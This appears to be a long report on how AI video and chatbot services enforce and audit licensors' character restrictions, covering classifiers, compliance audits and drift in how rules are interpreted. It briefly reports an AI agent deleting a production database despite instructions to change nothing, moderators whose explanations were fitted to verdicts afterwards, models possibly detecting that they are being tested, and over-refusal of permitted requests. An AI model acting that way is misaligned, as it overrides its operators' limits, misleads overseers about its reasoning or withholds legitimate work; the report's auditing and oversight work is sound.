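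Applying several policies at once is hard for these classifiers too. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the right verdict under every policy for 46.3% of the test items and the smaller one for 43.6%. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. One wrong verdict makes the whole item count as wrong, so a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right on only about 48% of items, if its errors were independent.

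*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with written policies and asked models to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. In the easiest version, the rules were independent. A harder version added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote those rules in an invented vocabulary. Models either read the whole policy at once or judged one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted for them. The table gives the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

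| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An operator that uses deny-overrides doesn't always need the full list of broken clauses, since one is enough to block a scene, and the average conversation in this test broke five to seven rules. But it does need the right clause to ask for an exception.

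The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% is a strong reason to run the classifier on one clause at a time, with its exceptions. For the studio, the classifier would read the ban on frightening content and the permission for friendly ghosts, but nothing from the publisher. A scene with ten applicable clauses needs ten checks, which take more compute but can run in parallel.

Judging one rule at a time barely helped with policies written in an invented vocabulary. This matters because licensors also use words with their own definitions, such as Disney's "hero assets" or the studio's "frightening". Zhang and colleagues also traced many mistakes to models that matched a keyword without checking the context. Some models treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. A classifier that makes this mistake might flag the fox for saying "there's no monster here".

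Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested them on the same image under different rules and found that they often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy. Such a classifier might learn that ghosts are frightening and keep flagging them even after the studio allows friendly ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a classifier to judge images under whichever policy it receives, so sexual images blocked under one policy can pass under another that permits them. *SingGuard* (2026) handles both images and text and names the rule that the content broke, which an operator could use to identify the licensor.

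### Training on the policy

An operator can also train the policy into a model. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent classifier of this type from the AI company Reflection. It takes no policy as input and scores each request or reply in 14 categories of harm.

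Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven open models and gave Iris's policy to those that could take one as input. With each model limited to wrongly flagging at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful replies, while the next best model caught 65.7%. The other models also used about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item. The benchmark was Reflection's own, however, and the best general-purpose reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris on public tests.

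The comparison also showed that classifiers that reason before answering tend to be almost certain either way, so an operator can't easily make them slightly stricter for one licensor and slightly more lenient for another. With Iris, the operator can set a different threshold for each category.

The drawback is the amount of data needed. Reflection trained Iris on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored. No studio will rule on 60,000 storyboards, and if a studio later changed its rule on ghosts, many of the labels would be wrong.

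Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, can reduce the number of examples. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tested it on three moderation tasks at Meta. For each training example, the model writes several answers and the software gives each one a reward. It then compares each reward Rᵢ with the average μ and the spread σ of the group,

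Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

and adjusts the model to make answers with a high A more likely. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched models that had learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples in the usual way.

According to Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples themselves. Training expert reviewers then takes about two months. Once trained, they produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

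The choice of examples also matters. According to PPC Land, the researchers had a model answer each of 677 examples several times and selected the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 worked about as well as ordinary training on the full dataset. Such examples resemble the borderline cases an operator sends to its licensors anyway, and a large studio could realistically rule on sixty of them.

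Rewarding only correct verdicts shrank the models' explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became empty. In other runs the explanations stayed fluent, but the models fitted them to the verdict afterwards instead of basing them on the policy. An operator couldn't rely on such explanations to tell the studio why it blocked a clip. Meta's Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the length, format and quality of the reasoning.

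Besides training a classifier, an operator could train the generating model itself. OpenAI says it now teaches its safety policies directly to its main reasoning models. This approach suits rules that rarely change and apply to everyone, such as a ban on sexual images of children, but it suits licences badly. If the operator trains the model to keep the fox away from frightening scenes and the studio later relaxes that condition, the model may keep refusing those scenes. The operator would then have to retrain it or try to override the training with a prompt.

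It is better to train a model to follow whatever clauses it receives, as the two projects on image classifiers try to do. The licensors' conditions then stay in text that the operator can edit.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Live characters leave very little time for checking. When Fortnite's Darth Vader swore in James Earl Jones's voice on launch day, Epic rushed out a fix. The fix was probably a change to a prompt or a filter, because retraining and retesting a model takes much longer.

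Swearing is one of the easiest things to catch. If a system writes each reply as text before voicing it, ordinary software can check the text against a list of banned words almost instantly. But a word list can't catch a politely worded reply that Jones's family would find disrespectful. The operator needs a classifier for that, and the player has to wait while it runs.

Newer classifiers are designed to shorten the wait. *SingGuard* can give a quick verdict when it is confident and otherwise reason through the rules one by one. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in an editable tree and finds the relevant branch before judging the content. In tests on AI agents, a language model trained as a judge took 4.80 seconds per task on average, while *Jev-Guard*'s check took 1.33 seconds, which is still a noticeable pause in a conversation.

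The operator could instead play the reply at once and check it afterwards, as OpenAI sometimes does with Safety Reasoner. The operator can then stop a conversation that is going wrong, but the player has already heard the first bad line. For a famous voice, a short pause to check the reply first is usually better. The character can fill the pause with a stock phrase that the licensor has approved or, for Vader, with his heavy breathing.

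### What a licence change costs

| Method | When a clause changes | When a licence ends | Cost for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | Edit the text and retest | Delete the text | The model reads the clauses every time |
| Classifier that reads the policy | Edit the text and retest | Delete the text | One or more extra checks, which can be slow |
| Classifier trained on the policy | Collect new labels, retrain and retest | Ignore its score for that clause | One fast check |
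| Generating model trained on the policy | Collect new examples, retrain and retest everything | Retrain, or override the old behaviour with a prompt | Little or nothing |

Most operators should put the applicable clauses in the prompt and have a classifier check the output against each clause separately. Training a classifier is worthwhile for restrictions that many licensors share and seldom change, such as bans on nudity or gore. Ordinary software should handle any clause that doesn't require judgment.

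If the publisher has accepted the version of the haunted-house clip in which a slamming door makes the fox jump and then laugh, the prompt includes instructions to keep the hall dark and end on the laugh. One classifier call checks the clip against the studio's clause on frightening content, and others check it against the estate's clauses on the song's lyrics. The software adds the spoken credit after the fox has gone.

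The operator also has to make changes in the right order. When the studio's licence ends, the operator should block the fox in the rights register before deleting the studio's clauses. Otherwise, the model can briefly use the fox without restrictions. When a licence begins, the operator should install and test the clauses before making the character available.

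## Checking whether the model complies

Tests before launch cover only the scenes that somebody thought of. Users will ask for others, so each licensor needs evidence from the running service. An audit should measure both violations of the licensor's clauses and over-refusals. If it counted only violations, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The auditor should also be able to trace each decision to a clause. Under *CrossAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents that do scientific work, an auditor may block work only by citing a rule serious enough to justify it, and a report without citations is invalid. Missing evidence counts as a finding, never as a pass, and the auditor must escalate any question the evidence can't settle. Under similar rules for licences, a refusal logged without a clause number would count as a fault even if it was right.

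A clause needs far less testing if ordinary software enforces it than if a model does. Baracaldo calls the first kind of enforcement hard and the second soft. Soft enforcement failed when an AI agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. If ordinary software adds the singer's spoken credit, an auditor can read the code and try a few unusual cases. The studio's clause on frightening content depends on a model's judgment, so the auditor has to look at many clips.

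### Building and scoring the cases

The auditor should draw random cases from both the clips the service released and the requests it refused, since over-refusals never appear among released clips. The auditor also needs a sample of clips in which the detector found no licensed property. If the studio's cases come only from clips the detector labelled as containing the fox, the auditor will never see the clips where the detector missed it.

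Some combinations are too rare to turn up in a random sample, so the auditor has to construct requests for them. It should report these results separately, because constructed requests, like COPAL's, don't show how often users receive a violating response.

For each case, the auditor decides how the model should handle the request before seeing the output. For example, a user might ask for the studio's fox to sing a silly new song about soup in the haunted house, where the publisher has accepted scares that end in laughter.

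| Licensor | The clip must include | The clip must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | Nothing further | Blood, a corpse or danger at the end; another brand's name while the fox is present |
| Publisher | A dark hall and a scare that ends in a laugh | Nothing further |
| Estate | The spoken credit, after the fox has gone | Any endorsement, such as praise for a brand of soup |

The contract also requires the fox to sing about soup, because every licensor allows it and refusing would be an over-refusal. Each entry should include its clause number, so that reviewers can trace a failed case to the clause and its owner.

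COPAL provides good evidence for writing the contract first. Liu and colleagues compared several judge models with their 200 human verdicts.

| Judge | Errors it missed | Correct replies it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the handling contract | 30.4% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the full list of policies | 73.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 11.8% |
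| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 44.7% |

Without a contract, the same judge missed nearly three quarters of the errors, because it had to work out which policies applied and how they fitted together. The other judges differed mainly in strictness. GPT-5.5 caught every error but also flagged almost half of the correct replies, so an operator using it alone would send people many false alarms.

The contracts can contain mistakes too. OpenAI gives each test prompt a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks these rubrics. Staff write hypothetical replies, people label them as compliant or not, and a grader model scores them using the rubric. If the grader and the label disagree, a person finds out whether the rubric, the grader or the label was wrong. An operator already has labelled examples for this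 check in the storyboards that licensors accepted or rejected.

People and judge models should then score the outputs separately. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends judges from different companies, so that they don't all share the same biases. The operator must also decide in advance how to combine their verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's specification, the failure rate in the most disputed cases was 9.7% if two of the three judges had to agree that an output failed, and 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

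The auditor can settle disagreements caused by an oversight, such as a reviewer missing a logo. If the clause supports both readings, the case should go to the licensor, whose ruling becomes a precedent. Until the licensor answers, the auditor should report the case as undecided.

### How many cases a licensor needs

Suppose the model breaks a licensor's clauses in a share p of outputs. The chance that n independent cases contain no violation is

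(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true violation rate is 1%, an auditor who checks 300 cases has about a 5% chance of finding no violations. An auditor who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. When an auditor finds no violations in n cases, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. If the auditor finds one violation in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% may still be too high. If the service makes 100,000 clips of the fox each month, up to 1,000 of them could break the studio's rules. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a violation. The cases also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of the same request mostly test one situation, and 300 clips by one user aren't much better.

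Testing 300 cases for each of fifty licensors takes 15,000 cases. Even then, if the true violation rate were 1% for every licensor, two or three of them would show no violations by luck.

Testing each licensor separately doesn't establish how the model handles two licensors' clauses together. Fifty licensors form 1,225 pairs, so testing 300 cases per pair would take 367,500 cases. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SpecEval*, an audit of 16 language models, that a judge's verdict costs less than a cent, so judging that many text replies would cost under $4,000. Generating and judging that many videos would cost far more. At one minute per video, a person would need 6,125 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

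### Choosing which pairs to test

The operator can rank pairs by multiplying how often they meet by how much harm a failure would do. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | Clips per month | Harm of a failure (1–10) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and haunted house | 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| Fox and singer's voice | 900 | 6 | 5,400 |
| Singer's voice and haunted house | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Fox and racing game | 10 | 2 | 20 |

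The harm score should reflect who would see the clip, whether the operator could withdraw it in time, and what the licence says about breaches. Each licensor should score harm to its own property, but the operator has to put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, a nervous licensor could get most of the testing by scoring everything 10.

The ranking leaves out whether the two licensors' clauses affect each other. In COPAL, models rarely failed when several rules applied but didn't interact. If the racing-game company only requires its logo to stay the right colour, that clause is unlikely to interfere with the studio's. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether rules could plausibly apply to the same request and whether their effects conflicted. A typical company in their test had 29 rules, which form 406 pairs, but they built that company's test requests from only about eight combinations.

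Fully testing the 40 highest-ranked pairs takes 12,000 cases, compared with 367,500 for every pair. The operator can then draw another 300 cases at random from clips that contain any of the other pairs. If none of these contains a violation, the combined violation rate for the other pairs is probably below 1%, although one rare pair could still fail every time. The operator should therefore test some pairs however rarely they appear together, such as a children's character and any property meant for adults.

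### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of this arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every violation and raises no false alarms. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it passes. The flags include the violations it caught and the compliant outputs it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

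Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 3% of clips, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%.

Among 10,000 clips, about 114 break a clause. The judge flags 102 of these, but it also flags 198 clips that comply, so nearly two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

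The correction can also raise a figure. COPAL's main judge had a sensitivity of 0.696 and a specificity of 0.953. If the judge erred at these rates across the whole test, the reported error rate of 33.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 44%.

When violations are rare, the corrected violation rate depends heavily on specificity. In the example with 3% observed, a specificity of 0.97 would give a true rate of zero, and 0.99 would give 2.2%. The auditor can't easily measure specificity that precisely. With 300 human-checked compliant clips, the specificity estimate is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way, and reducing that to half a point takes about 3,000 clips.

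Having people review every flag is usually easier. If 1% of the 15,000 single-licensor cases are violations, the same judge flags about 430, of which 135 are real violations. People can check 430 clips in a few days, after which the judge's specificity no longer matters.

Missed violations are harder to find. In this example the judge misses 15 among the more than 14,500 clips it passed, and a random sample of 300 of those clips would probably contain none of them. The auditor can instead give the judge clips known to be violations and count how many it catches. If it catches 90%, finding no violations in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 1.1% instead of 1%. The known violations should resemble the ones users cause by accident, because a judge that catches a bloody corpse may miss a threatening shadow.

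### Audits of published behaviour rules

No public audit has covered a policy built from many licences, but researchers have tested models against the behaviour rules that AI companies publish. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by that same model. They used OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules Google published for its Sparrow chatbot. They had a model generate prompts to test each statement in these documents, and kept 20 prompts per statement.

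Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on short, mostly everyday conversations about 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Their grader scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and they counted a reply as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used an AI agent to pressure models over many turns. They then checked each flagged conversation against the rules and ran a separate search for single-turn failures.

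| Audit | Rules | Test size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 118 statements from three companies | 2,360 prompts | Compliance of 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google |
| Guo and Wolfe | 225 clauses from OpenAI | 596 prompts | Compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Jakkli and colleagues | 205 rules from Anthropic and 197 from OpenAI | Seven models for each company's rules | Violations fell from 15.0% to 2.0% across Claude models and from 11.7% to 3.6% across GPT models |

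Newer models evidently follow long written policies better, which is encouraging for operators. However, Jakkli and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training on the rules, from better training in general, or from models detecting that they are being tested.

GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple prompts but only 11.7% of the adversarial conversations. The easier requests produced the higher failure rate because the two audits divided the rules differently and set different thresholds for a violation. A promise of "95% compliance" in a licence therefore means little unless the licence also specifies the test cases, the judge and the passing score.

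These audits also provide little evidence about whether a model follows any single rule. If twenty prompts produce no violations, the upper confidence limit on the violation rate is still about 14%, and OpenAI's test has fewer than three prompts per clause. That many prompts are enough to compare whole models, but a licensor with four clauses needs many more test cases for each clause.

Judges sometimes applied a rule's wording too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required models to give generic advice and a disclaimer. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend who had nearly drowned, three models gave detailed instructions, and every judge marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models served the rule's purpose and that its wording was at fault. A judge could make the same mistake with the studio's ban on naming other brands if the fox said "apple" while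 eating one.

People were hardly more consistent. Three people labelled 60 replies from *SpecEval*, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.23 for one pair and about 0, no better than chance, for the other two. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to most replies being compliant. If two reviewers each flagged 5% of replies at random, they would agree on about 90% of them, yet kappa would be 0. An operator should therefore not treat a high agreement rate as proof that its reviewers understand a clause.

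Agreement was much higher in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 997 replies, drawn evenly from five ways of framing the request, and all three agreed on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.88). Two judge models agreed on 96.3% of more than 20,000 replies, but on only 92.4% when the request had a covert framing. An auditor should therefore measure agreement for each kind of case, because an average could hide poor agreement on requests that describe the fox without naming it.

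### Who should do the audit

The operator has the logs, the rights register and every licensor's clauses, so it can test continuously and cheaply, but it has a reason to report good results. Using its own model as the judge adds a smaller bias. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored its own replies slightly higher under its own company's rules.

A licensor knows best what it meant by its restrictions, and it can test the service as a customer, without special access. Such tests can find violations but not measure their rate, because the licensor chooses the requests and can't see what other users receive. Some licensors may also have a reason to look for breaches, such as wanting to renegotiate the fee.

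A joint committee gives both the rights-holder and the developer a say. Axios reported in December 2025 that Disney and OpenAI had created a joint steering committee to monitor what users made with Sora for violations of a "voluminous brand appendix". The appendix described uses Disney didn't want for its characters, and was evidently much more detailed than the public announcement. Axios didn't report who sat on the committee or how it would settle disagreements, and the partnership began winding down a few months later, so there is little evidence of how well the arrangement worked.

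By that description, the committee looked for violations but not for harmless requests that Sora refused. Its independence was also limited because Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which would have given Disney a financial interest in the company it was monitoring.

This arrangement becomes awkward with fifty licensors. A single committee would expose each licensor's terms and disputes to the rest, while fifty separate committees would take a lot of the operator's time and couldn't easily discuss clips that involve two licensors. An outside firm can examine the whole system under a confidentiality agreement. But the firm depends on whoever pays it, and the perfect scores that advertising verifiers gave their clients are a reason to check its work.

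For most operators, the best arrangement is to run the tests themselves and have an outside firm draw its own random sample from the logs and score it again. The licensors rule on disputed cases and can also test the service themselves. The firm should choose its sample after the operator has submitted its results, so the operator can't prepare the cases the firm will check.

### What a licensor may see

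The clip and the request that produced it are the most convincing evidence of a violation. But the request may contain a child's name or a photograph of the user's home, and the clip may include another licensor's property. A licensor's interest in its character doesn't entitle it to read everything users write about that character.

An operator can protect users' privacy in its audit sample as COPAL did in its study of real chatbot traffic. The company that supplied the conversations removed names, account numbers, addresses and other personal details before anyone labelled them, and excluded conversations that it couldn't clean adequately. Liu and colleagues told the labellers not to guess who the users were, and published only totals. Clips are harder to clean than text, because the evidence may be the very face or voice that needs to be hidden. If cleaning would remove the evidence, the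 outside firm can inspect the original and give the licensor a written description.

When a licensor has to rule on a disputed scene, the operator can often generate a similar one by rewriting the user's request. A studio can then decide, for example, whether a shadow is too threatening without seeing a real user's clip. The outside firm should confirm that the substitute has the same disputed feature, since the operator could otherwise submit a milder version.

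Other licensors' terms need different protection. If a clip of the fox in the haunted house breaks the studio's clause, the report can include that clause and the fact that another company's property was present, but leave out the publisher's terms. The studio may still guess whose property it was if the service has only one haunted house. For tests of live chatbots, Liu and colleagues proposed making details vaguer, or withholding a transcript, whenever the information would narrow the source to too few organisations. An operator could similarly combine the fox's results with other licensors' property into one figure covering at least five companies.

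The drawback of this protection is that a single figure can hide a high failure rate for one pair of licensors. The outside firm should therefore see the results for every pair and tell both licensors when their pair's failure rate exceeds an agreed limit. Each licensor needs to know only which of its own clauses the model broke and what the operator will change.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish evidence of how they enforce their rules as well as how their models behave. Some of the enforcement evidence is commercially sensitive, and a list of what a company monitors could help people evade its filters. Chan suggests that documents for a client, such as a government, can contain fewer redactions than public ones. A licensor is in a similar position and could reasonably ask who is responsible for its clauses, how quickly the operator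 acts on a violation, and what happened in each serious incident.

Chan also warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. An operator might likewise try to persuade the estate to give up its clause against mockery because the judge handles it badly. The audit report should therefore list every clause in the licence, including those the auditor couldn't test.

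An operator could show rights-holders which policy its model is using while revealing very little about anyone else's restrictions. Chan describes signed records from the hardware that would let outsiders verify that a model is running with the published system prompt. An operator could adapt this by having its software record a digital fingerprint of each policy file it loads. The studio could compare that fingerprint with the one for the version it approved, and confirm that its clauses were in force without seeing the publisher's.

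## Detecting changes in how restrictions are interpreted

Suppose the operator's classifier passes a clip of the fox with a friendly ghost in March but blocks the same clip in September, although the studio's clause still allows friendly ghosts. This is interpretive drift, a change over time in how a person or model applies the same restriction to the same cases. The operator may first notice drift as a rise in refusals, but refusals can also rise for other reasons.

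### Changes that resemble drift

The licensor may have changed the text, which can happen often. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026), which covers Fortnite's rules for creators, has 15 dated entries between 27 June 2025 and 29 April 2026. On 5 August 2025 Epic began to allow unrealistic blood on fantasy creatures, provided it isn't red. A checker that blocked a dragon with green blood in July and passed it in September would have applied the rules correctly both times.

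Some entries change what a rule covers by changing a definition. Epic bans obscene text in an island's "metadata", and it expanded the definition of that term to include announcements in December 2025 and promotional screenshots in March 2026.

It can be hard to tell whether a new text should change any verdicts. Epic Games' *Clarifications to Fortnite Island Creator Rules* (2025) added a subrule against recreating Epic's own assets and presented it as a clarification of the rule on intellectual property. One creator replied that Epic kept rejecting a map under that rule, and suspected a bug. Epic Games' *Fortnite Creator Rules Updates* introduced a subrule on song lyrics as a "specific reminder" of the existing age limits. Violation notices about music now cite the new subrule, so a count of violations by rule number would include a new category even if Epic judged every song as before.

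Licensors also change their own rules. According to Epic Games' *Introducing the LEGO® Brick Editor and LEGO Bloom Tycoon Template* (2025), the LEGO rules gained a ban on recreating existing LEGO sets in June 2025, when Epic released a tool for building with single LEGO bricks.

Epic Games warns that its log "doesn't include every change", so an operator that depends on someone else's rules should save complete dated copies and compare them. It should also store the rule's wording with each ruling, because rule numbers can go out of date. The marketing section of Epic's current rules refers readers to Rule 1.16 for age ratings, but Rule 1.16 concerns misuse of Epic's systems.

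A second possibility is that users have started asking for different things. Suppose the classifier blocks 30% of ghost scenes and 2% of all others. If ghost scenes rise from 5% of requests to 25% at Halloween, the share it blocks rises from 3.4% to 9%, even though it treats each scene as before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls a change in the inputs data drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that data drift by itself can also make an unchanged judge model agree less with people.

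Verdicts also vary at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models' decisions about whether to refuse harmful requests changed between runs. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's choices least random, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper recommends running each request at least three times.

An operator can test each explanation separately.

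| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The text changed | Give the same model the old text and the new text |
| The mix of requests changed | Judge the same stored cases again and see whether the verdicts stay the same |
| The verdicts vary at random | Run the same version twice and count the changes |

If the text of the restrictions is the same but the verdicts on stored cases differ by more than they do between repeat runs, the interpretation has changed.

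### Why interpretations drift

A new model version is the best-documented cause of changes in how restrictions are interpreted. The problem predates today's language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, varied between evaluation periods.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the same form and instructions. On a sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured acceptance for 82% of those it reviewed, and Opus 5.5, released in September, for 12%. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points. Rerunning the same model on the small sample changed whether it favoured acceptance for at most five papers.

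This was partly because the newer model found more faults. It listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one, and another model judged that the papers' text supported more than 80% of each version's points. Similarly, a new classifier might block the fox's clip because of a menacing shadow that the old classifier missed.

But newer models aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They found three kinds of change, which need different responses.

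| Change in the scores | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores move in the same direction | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the passing score |
| The cases change order | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Judge the cases again or keep the old model |
| The scores no longer separate good from bad | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score | Don't use the new model |

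The Mistral model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed the fault. It also scored computer code normally, separating good from bad. Because good results elsewhere may not carry over, an operator has to test a new judge on clips from the operator's own licensors.

Providers don't always announce changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused many more requests involving Wikipedia pages related to Israel on 1 September 2025 than on 18 August, while GPT-5 showed no such rise.

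The operator can cause drift itself by editing the prompt around a clause. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a judge model to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. Its average scores for summaries fell by 10–23% of the scale, depending on which quality it was scoring. Palla and colleagues found that edits that only tidy the formatting can also change verdicts. In Guo's tests, though, prompt changes moved a model's acceptance share by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

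Adding a new licensor's clauses can change how a model interprets an existing one. For example, a toy company might join the service and ban "spiders, clowns and dark rooms". If the model receives that list alongside the studio's clause, it might start to treat dark rooms as frightening for the fox too, although the studio allows them. No study has measured this effect between licensors. The operator can check for it by judging the studio's stored cases before and after adding the new clauses, and can prevent it in the classifier by checking each licensor's clauses separately.

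Precedents can shift a clause's meaning as they accumulate. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system, developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, that decides by precedent. It retrieves the 16 most similar past cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Adding or relabelling cases therefore changes later decisions without any change to the models. If the studio accepted one clip of a friendly ghost and later rejected three ghost clips because they ended in a chase, a vote like this could reject the next friendly ghost three to one, although the studio never withdrew its first ruling.

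People's interpretations can change as well. A new brand manager at the studio may find a slammed door too frightening, while the model still applies the previous manager's rulings exactly. The operator would see more complaints from the studio but no change in the model's verdicts.

Finally, the social meaning of a word can shift. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how AI moderators treat reclaimed slurs, insults that the people they target have adopted for their own use. The estate's ban on mockery raises the same difficulty, because a harmless nickname can become an insult within a few months. If the model still allows the nickname after that, its old and new verdicts will match, and only a new ruling from the estate would expose the error.

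### Comparing two versions on 1,000 cases

To measure drift, the operator needs a frozen case set, a fixed collection of cases that it judges again after each change to the model or the policy. For example, the operator could run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same 1,000 clips under the same clauses.

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 80 | 20 | 100 |
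| Old version passes | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of clips that get the same verdict from both versions:

(80 + 840) / 1,000 = 92%.

Most of the agreement between the two versions comes from clips that neither would ever flag. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They had models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky and added more and more detail to the policy in the prompt. Between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, yet the added detail roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. When a model flags only a few posts in a hundred, halving that number hardly affects overall agreement.

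Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The old version flags 10% of clips and the new one 14%. If they chose clips independently at those rates, they would agree on

0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86 = 78.8%

of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two versions cover:

(0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.62.

This is a much less comfortable figure than 92%, but it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

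McNemar's test addresses direction. It ignores the 920 clips with unchanged verdicts and looks only at the 80 that changed. If the changes were random, about 40 would go each way. In fact, 20 clips went from flagged to passed and 60 from passed to flagged. The test statistic is the squared difference between these numbers, divided by their sum:

(20 − 60)² / (20 + 60) = 20.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons, and a value of at least 20 in fewer than 1 in 100,000. The new version is stricter, but the test doesn't show which version is right, so someone still has to look at the 80 clips.

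All three measures are needed because each can miss something. If the 80 changes had split evenly, agreement would still be 92% and kappa would still be about 0.62, but McNemar's statistic would be 0. The changes might then be noise, or they might be two opposite shifts, with 40 clips newly blocked under the studio's clauses and 40 newly passed under the estate's. To tell these apart, the operator should repeat the comparison for each clause and check how many decisions change between two runs of the old version.

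Recording which rule the model cites for each verdict also helps. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, two models that agreed on a post usually relied on similar rules. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, one cited the definition of rudeness more often, while the other more often cited its exceptions. If the new classifier has stopped citing the exception for friendly ghosts, the operator can start by investigating how it interprets that exception.

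A single licensor may have only a few dozen cases, which is enough to detect large shifts. If six verdicts change, chance alone would move them all in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Scores on a scale carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined five model version changes in essay marking, and all five shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays.

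Frequent testing produces false alarms. With fifty licensors and a 5% threshold, two or three would appear to have drifted in each round, on average, even if nothing had changed. Li simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a method designed for continuous checking. An operator without such a method can reduce false alarms by testing only at planned times, such as when the model changes, and using a stricter threshold.

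### Keeping the comparison possible

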